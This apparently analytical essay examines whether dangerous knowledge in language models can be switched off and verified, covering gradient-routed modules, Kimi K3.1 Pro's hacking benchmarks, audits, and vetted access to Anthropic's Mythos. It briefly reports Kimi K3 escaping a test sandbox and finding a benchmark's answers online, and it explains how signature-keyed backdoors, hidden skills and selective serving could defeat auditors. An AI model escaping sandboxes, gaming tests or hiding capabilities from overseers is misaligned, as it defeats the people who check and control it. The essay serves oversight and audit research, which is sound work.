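Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company's strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a context window of one million tokens. That is twice as much text as Roland and colleagues used per domain in their fine-tuning attack. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and 20 cents per million for text the model has already processed, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At those prices, asking a hundred questions about the same million tokens would cost about $22 plus the price of the answers, and the attacker would not need to know how to train a model.

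The attacker still needs the right papers, and someone who doesn't understand the subject may not know which ones to look for. A search tool does part of that work. Even so, planning an experiment is harder than looking up an answer in a supplied passage, because the relevant facts may be scattered across many papers that nobody thought to include.

A provider that hosts the model sees the prompt and runs the search tool. With the module off, specialist facts have to come in through the prompt or the search results, where a classifier can screen them. If the facts are still in the weights, a short, innocent-looking question may be enough to draw them out. Modules and filters therefore work better together than either does alone. But screening prompts still raises the dual-use problem, because a medical student who wants a summary of a paper on herpes latency uploads the same paper as someone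 who intends harm.

Withholding the search tool may not be enough either. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and found a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who holds the weights can also connect the model to any search tool and put any text in the prompt, with no provider monitoring them.

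### Working the facts out

When Roland and colleagues announced GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a question came up about whether it would stay useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any knowledge they lack. The reply on their page is that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods would still help. In its example, a user feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology text, from which the model derives instructions for a weapon. A developer that hosts the model could monitor that text and intervene before the model answered. The attacker would also have to pay for the model to read millions of tokens, which would be unnecessary if the model had virology in its weights.

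The monitoring argument is sound for hosted models, within the limits just described, but the cost argument is weaker. At Moonshot's prices, reading several million tokens costs less than a restaurant meal, so the price would hardly deter anyone. Other parts of re-deriving a field are probably bigger obstacles for an attacker, such as collecting the text and finding out which of the model's conclusions are wrong.

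The reply does not address continual learning or reasoning, the two harder parts of the question. A model that learned continually would change its own weights as it worked, so reading virology papers for one customer could put virology knowledge back into the core for all customers. The provider would have to route that learning as carefully as it routed pretraining, or keep each customer's updates separate. A model that reasoned its way from ordinary biology to the missing facts would need no suspicious documents, so the provider could screen only the request, the model's reasoning and its answer.

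How much a model can recover by reasoning depends on the kind of fact. A model that knows enough chemistry can calculate some properties of a molecule it has never read about. But many facts in virology are accidents of evolution that people discovered by experiment. A model can't work out which mutation weakens a particular vaccine strain if nothing it has learned is relevant to the question.

Ordinary text may contribute more to the dangerous skill than a developer expects. The blog post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a sufficiently capable model will learn dangerous information from text wrongly labelled as safe, if that information helps to predict the text. Something similar could happen even with perfect labels. A clinical report, a patent and a textbook chapter might each be harmless but together imply a fact that none of them states. A model that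 reasons better would infer more of these facts, so labels that are adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next.

There is almost no direct evidence on how much of a missing skill a model can re-derive by reasoning. The GRAM models are too small to reason well, and the compute ratio would miss the effect because it is measured without giving the model time to think. A model with a low ratio on virology could do much better on a virology problem if it could reason for an hour first.

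### Skills made of ordinary abilities

Cybersecurity raises a different problem because repairing software takes nearly all the skills that writing an exploit does. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. To write one, an attacker reads code, finds a mistake, works out what the program will do when the mistake is triggered, and then writes and debugs code until the attack works. A developer can put papers about hacking into a module, but the ability to read and debug code has to stay in the core because so many customers want it.

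Moonshot met this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot did more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data, which developers typically add between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

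The company measured the effect on an internal benchmark of exploit development. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing while its usual protections are on. These are the scores, as Constantin reports them:

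| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro gained 57 points over K3 without the cuts and almost 48 with them, so about five-sixths of the improvement survived. The cuts look somewhat more effective when measured by failures, since the released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% rate of the version without cuts. That version already solves about nine tasks in ten, which leaves little room to measure a difference on this benchmark, and the gap might be wider on harder flaws.

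Outside tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking. Franzen reports results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on one cybersecurity test rose from 58% to 95%. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of realistic coding tasks, rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. Hacking and practical coding both improved far more than academic knowledge, as one would expect if hacking and coding rely mostly on the same abilities.

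The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models Anthropic released in June. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range.

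According to Maier, Moonshot aimed to release open weights that would not extend the frontier of hacking ability. The company never promised that the model would be harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and the institute's comparison with a model from June is consistent with that. But an attacker who found the released K3.1 Pro too weak could have used DeepSeek's open model, which did better on Moonshot's benchmark.

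Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data. The reinforcement learning included security tasks, which makes the first claim doubtful. The second claim fits the scores well, but the experiment did not cleanly test whether hacking can be separated from programming. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so cutting text from the later stages left in place whatever K3 had already learned about security. The benchmark also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model is given most of the specific facts it needs and is tested mainly on general skill. Removing knowledge should lower scores least on this kind of benchmark.

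A GRAM module would be trained on security text from the beginning of pretraining, so turning it off might remove more of the skill. Nobody knows whether it would, because Roland and colleagues tested only how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers. A model could get worse at that and still be just as good at breaking into a computer.

### A strong model that was poor at hacking

Kimi K3's test results appear to show that the skills can be separated. The UK institute and its American counterpart at NIST, the US standards agency, tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the US models that were best at hacking reached 28.5. K3 was also far behind on exploit development.

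The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this to an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's cybersecurity filters would have kept many hacking answers out of those outputs, so K3 might have learned Fable's programming skills without its hacking skills. If so, leaving examples of a skill out of the training data can limit that skill even in a capable model.

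But K3's weakness probably has a simpler explanation, a lack of general skill. It solved only 13% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it was poor at long practical coding tasks of any kind. When Moonshot trained it further on a broad range of tasks that excluded security, its exploit score more than doubled. Any protection this lack of skill gave lasted about three months.

### Does the danger lie in facts or in skill?

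The evidence only partly supports the idea that switchable knowledge protects best where the danger depends on rare facts, as in virology, and least where it depends on general skill, as in cybersecurity.

The filtering results tentatively suggest that cybersecurity skill is harder to remove than weapons knowledge. Filtering out weapons-related text reduced the margin over guessing by a third in the model that Chen and colleagues tested, while Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's exploit score by about a tenth. But Chen and colleagues filtered from the start and Moonshot did not, and a test of knowledge is not comparable to a test of working exploits. Rank gating also produced no acceptable cybersecurity profile, though it barely suppressed anything else either.

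GRAM's own figures show much less contrast. With the modules off, the 800-million-parameter model scored almost as high on virology as on cybersecurity. Lisp separated the most cleanly by far, and writing Lisp is a skill, though it shares little with the rest of the training text. How much a domain overlaps with the rest of the training text therefore seems to predict separation better than whether it consists of facts or skills. Virology overlaps partly, since its specialist facts depend on a lot of ordinary biology and laboratory practice that nobody would want to remove.

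A fact can be rare in the training data but still easy to look up, like most of the virology in GRAM's module, so an attacker can supply it in the prompt. Keeping the module off gives much stronger protection for unpublished material, such as a company's private code.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 categories of dangerous knowledge that a developer might want to route separately, and some are easy to place on this scale. The code of the system that runs the model is secret and specific, so it should suit a module well. Manipulation mostly uses abilities that a model also needs to comfort a user or teach a class, so a manipulation module would probably hold the textbook terminology and leave the skill in the core.

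Two experiments could overturn this view. In one, a developer would route all security text to a module from the first day of pretraining, train the model to program very well, and test it on real exploit tasks with the module off. If the model still programmed well but solved few of the tasks, hacking would be separable from programming, and the K3.1 Pro result would mean only that Moonshot had started too late.

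The other experiment would give a strong reasoning model a search tool and test it on realistic virology tasks, once with its virology module on and once with it off. If the two scores were close, switching the module off would offer little protection, even in the domain where this approach is supposed to work best. Repeating the tasks without the search tool would then show how much of the skill came back through search and how much the model had worked out for itself or never lost.

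## Can an outsider verify that the skill is off?

A developer who tells a regulator that a model's virology module is off makes three claims. The routing claim is that hazardous text went to the module during training, as the method requires. The removal claim is that the model lacks the skill when the module is off, rather than still having it but not showing it. The serving claim is that users get the version with the module off.

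Verifying that the skill is off takes two kinds of evidence. Careful testing can show that the model has little knowledge of virology when the module is off, but not whether the provider has turned it off. Cryptography can help check that by showing which weights produced an answer, though it can't show whether those weights contain knowledge of virology.

An outsider checking a filter only has to find out whether it is running and how well it works, because training involves no routing and nobody claims that the skill is gone. A tester can learn a lot about both by sending requests that the filter should block. A module is harder to judge this way, because a poor answer about virology could mean that the model doesn't know, is declining to help, or was trained to answer badly.

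### Checking the training records

To check the routing claim for a GRAM model, an auditor would need four kinds of record:

- the training text, with its labels and the classifier that produced them
- a log of every batch in order, including the random choices of when to update the core and which module to pair with ordinary text
- the training code and its settings
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the optimisers' state, saved at intervals during training

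The auditor could then replay parts of the run by starting from one checkpoint, running the logged batches through the training code and checking whether the weights match the next checkpoint. GRAM also allows a more precise test, because a virology batch should leave the modules for other domains unchanged and, about half the time, the core as well. Roland and colleagues give each part of the model its own optimiser, so every weight in an unchanged part should be exactly the same before and after. The 800-million-parameter run had only about 175 virology updates, so an auditor with a checkpoint from just before each one could replay them all.

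Replaying a run exactly is difficult in practice because chips often add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences make otherwise identical runs diverge. Some companies already train with software that avoids this, which reportedly makes training about 5% slower.

A successful replay shows that the developer followed the procedure, but not that the labels were right. The auditor would also have to search the text labelled as ordinary for virology that the classifier missed. The log must also cover everything up to the model's release, because later fine-tuning could teach the core what pretraining had kept out of it. Even complete records would not show how much virology GRAM's core had learned from the batches that updated it, so the auditor would still have to test the model.

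Such records reveal trade secrets and may include the hazardous text itself, so developers have reasons to keep them private. An auditor would probably have to work on the developer's premises. Some researchers hope that cryptography can replace part of the trust this requires. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a system called Proof-of-Training, which deals with where a model's weights and data came from.

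Without the records, an auditor who has the weights can only look for traces of routing. Turning on the virology module should improve the model's predictions of virology text without changing its predictions of other text. The auditor could also repeat the test by Shilov and colleagues, which measures whether the gradient from hazardous text is concentrated in the removable weights. But these tests can't establish how the module came to behave as it does. A developer could train an ordinary model, use unlearning to hide its virology and add a virology adapter, and the result might look much the same in both tests. An auditor who can only query the model learns almost nothing about how it was trained.

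### Does the model lack the skill or hide it?

The simplest test of the removal claim is to ask the model questions. A good tester uses expert questions, worked examples and automated searches for prompts that draw out better answers. The tester should also get a version without refusal training, because otherwise a refusal can look like ignorance.

Prompting can disprove the removal claim but can't prove it. One prompt that produces expert virology shows that the skill is there, but a hundred failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The password-locked models described earlier are the extreme case, because a tester has no realistic chance of guessing a long random password.

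Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it can bring out skills that no known prompt will, as it did with the password-locked models. However, fine-tuning on virology text also teaches virology, so improvement alone doesn't show that the model already had the skill. The auditor needs to compare the model with a similar one that never had the skill. GRAM passed such a comparison on children's stories.

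That comparison model probably won't exist for a commercial model, because GRAM is meant to avoid the cost of training a filtered model at full size. A smaller filtered model would be a poor substitute because it would learn at a different speed. An auditor could instead use Deeb and Roger's method, which is to fine-tune the model on some virology facts and test whether it improves on others that can't be inferred from them.

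An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read an answer from those numbers while the model works on a question. If the probe finds the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the model has the knowledge but isn't using it. But the probe may have learned the subject from its own training examples, and a simple probe may miss knowledge that the model stores in a complicated form.

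### Gate or filter?

Vanagas and colleagues used probes to examine the rank-gating profiles they had built for Qwen3-1.7B, which restrict a model by dropping terms from its tables of weights. They call a profile a gate if it removes knowledge, and a filter if it leaves the knowledge in place and only spoils the answers. Their measure is:

masking gap = fall in the model's accuracy − fall in the probe's accuracy

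A large positive gap means the answers got worse while the knowledge stayed readable. The probe read the final layer at the point where the model chooses its answer. The researchers fitted it on the half of the questions they had used to search for profiles and scored it on the held-out half. To measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising, they fitted another to randomly shuffled answers. They also built a pure filter for comparison by scrambling the unrestricted model's scores for the four answer letters after it had finished computing.

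On the held-out questions, the masking gap was 13% of the pure filter's for the biology profile, 7% for chemistry, and −5% for cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that, at usable settings, their profiles remove knowledge rather than mask it. The test can detect masking, since one candidate's gap was 52% of the pure filter's, though that candidate raised perplexity by 26%, far over the limit.

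The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a profile that suppresses little can't have a large gap. The biology profile lowered the model's score by only 3.8 of its 40.1 points above chance. If all of that loss had been masking, the gap would still have been only about a tenth of the pure filter's, so a result of 13% doesn't rule masking out. The chemistry result is weak for a different reason, which is that the probe missed much of the model's chemistry knowledge. Even with the unrestricted model, the probe scored only 34.3%, compared with 47.8% for the model itself. Probes in every layer could still read the suppressed subjects after all the restricted layers, as expected when the profiles remove so little.

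Probes need access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have, so Vanagas and colleagues also tried to detect hidden knowledge from outputs alone. They reasoned that adding a second restriction might disturb a mask, causing some correct answers to return, but should not undo real removal. If so, the profiles with the largest masking gaps should also recover the most performance when combined with others. An auditor could look for this recovery using only the model's outputs.

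The researchers registered this prediction before looking at the held-out half of the questions. On the first half, the correlation between masking gap and give-back across 13 profiles was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On the held-out half it was −0.39, which could easily be chance with so few profiles. They reported the audit as a failure.

The paper traces the early success to a flaw in both measurements. The researchers had fitted the probes and chosen the profiles on the first half of the questions, which inflated both numbers together. On new questions, no profile restored performance on average, so the audit had nothing to predict. The failure shows that an auditor should bring questions the developer has never seen, because a developer can fool itself, as well as others, with questions it used to build the restriction. It doesn't show that audits based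 on outputs can never work.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

All these tests assume that a hidden skill leaves a trace that a tester might find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can sometimes avoid leaving one. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could secretly sell applicants a small change to their profile, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

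Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a signature check to any finished classifier. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature, which would take an impractical amount of computing. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't make it easier to find a new one.

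The proof covers classifiers, but the idea applies to language models in principle, since a prompt is long enough to contain a signature. A dishonest developer could sell a model with "virology off" that answers virology questions whenever the prompt contains the right code. No one would discover this just by querying the model, however long they tried. The developer could also be the only one able to use this backdoor, so the danger is from an insider keeping access rather than from ordinary users.

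The theorem covers fewer kinds of model when the auditor has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that remain undetectable in that case for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. They did not prove that this is possible with a transformer. An auditor who has the weights and code of a GRAM model might therefore find a backdoor, though no theorem guarantees it.

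A backdoor that restores knowledge of a whole field also has to store that knowledge somewhere. Answering virology questions takes stored expertise, unlike changing a loan decision, and fine-tuning or probes might reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's normal answers. The theorem doesn't settle whether a clever developer could disguise the knowledge as well. It also doesn't apply to knowledge that leaks into the core by accident, because nobody has used cryptography to hide it.

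Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The customer could train the model further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive that. A better defence is for the developer to prove that it ran the training correctly. The paper's backdoors for simple models follow the honest procedure on honest data and tamper only with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The verifier could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. GRAM uses random numbers to set its starting weights and to decide which batches update the core, so an auditor could insist on choosing them before the run begins. This works only if the auditor is involved from the start, and proving a training run takes considerably more computation than doing it.

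### Which version is answering?

Most research on the serving claim concerns ordinary commercial fraud, in which a provider charges for an expensive model and secretly answers some requests with a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting this from the text of the answers. An earlier classifier had identified, with about 98% accuracy, which of several different models wrote a passage. In the paper's tests, such classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. Asking a model to name itself was also unreliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different name.

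A provider can defeat many tests by cheating only on some requests, or by recognising likely test questions and sending those to the genuine model. A tester can learn more from the scores a model gives to possible next words than from its text, but as of March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic, did not show these scores to customers.

The best recent results from text alone come from *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor runs a private copy of the advertised model and scores how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still very surprising. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in charges and took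 two to eight minutes of computing on one chip.

The researchers tested the audit on 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the median detection rate was 99%. At 5%, the median was about 55%, and individual rates ranged from 0% to 96%. The hardest substitute to detect was an older release of the same model at the same size. In one set-up, the audit never caught this substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and caught it 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

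A secretly active module would probably be even harder to detect. GRAM trains the core to give similar results on ordinary text whichever modules are on, so the auditor would have to ask about virology, and a dishonest provider would recognise those questions as a test. There would also be no cheated customer to report it, since a user who gets virology answers without permission has good reason to keep quiet.

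### Fingerprints, secure hardware and proofs

Stronger methods check the computation itself. They usually start from a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight is altered. A developer could publish the hash of the model that an auditor tested, and later checks could compare against it. With GRAM, though, a hash of the full file is the same whether the virology module is on or off, because the switch is a setting outside the weights. So the developer would have to include the settings in the hash or serve a file with the module deleted.

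A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the provider is running it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of the running model. The user hides three secret tokens in a real prompt and encrypts everything, so the provider can't tell which tokens are the test. The user then compares the model's raw scores for those tokens with a trusted list. When the same model ran twice, the scores differed by at most 10.9 in total because of rounding. After a single step of fine-tuning, they differed by at least 471. A module that adds its output in every layer should therefore be easy to detect, although nobody has tried this with GRAM. The method is slow because the model must run on encrypted text, and it needs a trusted party to prepare the list.

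*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations to detect unauthorised changes to it.

An auditor can also re-run a random sample of requests on trusted computers, using the provider's log of each prompt, answer and module setting. Each check takes roughly one extra run, so checking 1% of traffic adds about 1% to the computing bill. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can't re-run large models themselves. A regulator could if the provider gave it the weights, or it could supervise the re-runs on the provider's machines. The auditor would see users' private prompts, and the provider would need software that gives repeatable answers.

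Secure hardware removes the need to repeat the work. Schnabl and colleagues designed a system around enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that even its owner can't read or alter. It works in three steps:

1. The developer loads the encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hash of the weights to the test and its result. This signed statement is an attestation, and it goes into a public log.
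3. When an enclave later answers a user, it checks that its weights match the log and attaches a new attestation linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a factor of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, but they compare the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They estimate that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the factor to about five, but note that such chips could not yet work together in one enclave, which would exclude the largest models.

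The user still has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found several attacks on enclaves. An attestation is also limited by the test behind it. It can confirm that the model in use scored badly on a virology exam, but not that the exam would have exposed a hidden skill.

Cryptographic proofs don't depend on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to an answer showing that those weights produced it. Pal and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that such proofs made inference, the work of answering a prompt, thousands of times slower. By November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype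 for MoE models* that its overhead is 70 to 95 times. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open model, at 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip.

Proving every answer is still too expensive at that overhead, but a provider could prove only a sample. Proving 1% of answers would add roughly 70% to 95% to the cost of serving, and proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 10%. The provider would first have to commit to all its answers, so that it couldn't replace the bad ones after learning which the auditor had picked.

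### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a provider secretly turns the virology module on for 1% of requests, chosen at random. An auditor picks requests at random and runs a decisive check on each, meaning one that always detects an active module and never raises a false alarm. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the fraud, because it probably lands on an honest request. The chance that n checks all miss it is:

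0.99ⁿ

For n = 299, this is 0.0495, so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of catching the provider. If the provider handles a large number of requests, the number of checks needed depends on the rate of cheating, not on the number of requests. The last column shows the results if each check catches an active module only half the time.

| Requests with the module on | Decisive checks for a 95% chance | If each check catches half |
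|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The calculation has several assumptions, and a dishonest provider would try to break all of them. The auditor must choose from all the requests, including any that the provider would prefer to leave out of the log, and the provider must not know in advance which ones the auditor will check. Each check must also be decisive. A proof or a repeatable re-run comes close to that, but a test of the text does not. With 200 decisive checks, an auditor would catch a provider that cheated on 5% of requests more than 99.99% of the time, whereas the detection rate in *API-TAIL* was about 55% in the median case with the same number of requests. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest requests, 299 checks would produce about three false alarms at an honest provider.

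The least realistic assumption is that cheating is spread at random. A provider that wanted to help one government agency or favoured customer would turn the module on for that account alone. If the account made one request in a million, 299 random checks would have about a 0.03% chance of including one of its requests. The auditor's own test accounts would never have access to the module. To find such an exception, the auditor would have to inspect the settings for every account or require an attestation from every server.

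A provider could also pass the audit despite a lot of misuse. If it handled ten million requests a day and answered 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, with the virology module on, it would still have about a 74% chance of passing 299 decisive checks.

### What outside reviewers get to see

No production model is known to have a switchable module, so there is no audit of one to examine. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims, and its reviews show how much access an outsider gets in practice.

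Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions is low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it removed nothing.

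The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public report alone. Even the reviewers, though, were reading the company's account of its evidence. A review like this could find flaws in a developer's argument that a module was off, but it couldn't check the training log or detect a false module setting.

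Reviewers sometimes get more access. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and see its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Ten days of querying is enough to test a model by prompting it, but querying alone does not let reviewers run probes or replay the training.

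In a deeper assessment that autumn, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Greater access made independent disagreement possible, but the public can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

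*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't show that its findings are wrong, and it has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an auditor that the developer can shut out is a weak safeguard when the developer has something to hide, which is the case that matters most.

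Gyges also quotes a September 2026 commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, including to training pipelines. For a model with modules, this would be far more useful than a visit before launch, because evaluators present during training could choose the random numbers, keep their own copies of the logs and record the hash of the finished model.

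### Who can verify each claim today

Currently, only the developer and the people it allows to see its training records can check the routing claim for a commercial model. An independent laboratory could train its own small GRAM model to test whether the method works, but this wouldn't show that a company had used it properly.

Anyone with the weights, suitable test questions and modest computing power can test the claim that the skill has been removed. University laboratories can do this for an open model with its modules deleted, but a closed model can be tested only by its developer and any evaluators allowed to fine-tune it and read its internal states. Testers can disprove the claim or show that the skill stays weak against a stated amount of effort to recover it, but they can't prove that no backdoor exists.

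People who run an open model on their own computers can confirm the serving claim by checking the file's hash and settings. Customers of a hosted model can confirm it for their own answers only if the provider offers attestations or proofs, and published prototypes of these are still slow or expensive. A regulator that wants to know whether the provider has turned the module on for somebody else cannot find out through outside tests and needs access to all of the provider's servers and account settings.

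## Who gets the unrestricted version today, and how are they vetted?

Anthropic still offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is open only to users Anthropic has vetted. Even vetted users still face restrictions, because Anthropic loosens the filters only in the field for which it approved each user.

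### What happens to a blocked request

At the June 2026 launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, and users got a notice when this happened. Flagged requests included attempts to train another model on Fable's answers (distillation). By September, the newer Opus 5 was answering the flagged biology requests.

Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. How often a user met the filters would have depended on their work. Fable launched with almost all biology blocked, so a virologist would have met them constantly, while someone drafting letters might never notice them.

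The cybersecurity filters interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session than before, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September. Anthropic presents this as a fall in false positives, but part of it comes from allowing Fable to look for flaws in source code, which the filters used to block. Requests to write exploits, search compiled programs for flaws or carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points) still go to an Opus model.

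Version 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Equally strong safeguards therefore leave more risk than before, because a user who gets past them reaches a model that is better at hacking.

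### How a security team gets access

The main route to Mythos for security work is the Cyber Verification Program. It had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
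| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

An application goes through four steps:

1. **Identity.** An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
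2. **Security.** The applicant describes its work, and an organisation attests that it protects its accounts. For Defense Access, this means multi-factor login and replacing API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.
3. **Evidence of offensive work.** This applies to the higher tiers. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a catalogued software flaw. A company's in-house team needs proof of a security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and certificates or other evidence of its skill. For Specialized Access, the applicant must also show what it can't do with Red Team Access.
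4. **Activation.** After approval, an administrator at a large customer assigns the access to particular roles or workspaces. A company can therefore give its penetration testers one tier, its other security staff a lower one and everyone else ordinary Fable.

The checks are strictest where the permitted work is most dangerous. Defense Access is the easiest way in for an impostor, since an individual needs only a paid account, an ID and a plausible description of their work. Identity checks don't show what someone intends, although a criminal may hesitate to attach a real name to an attack. Anthropic enforces some of the security rules in software. For example, a workspace on its developer platform stays inactive until its key settings meet the requirements.

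Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may turn down an organisation if someone might divert the capability or a government might compel access to it. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, though government red teams can still apply for the middle tier.

Approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules address the problem of users pooling their answers, but they depend on customers keeping their promises or on Anthropic noticing when they don't.

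### Logs and withdrawal

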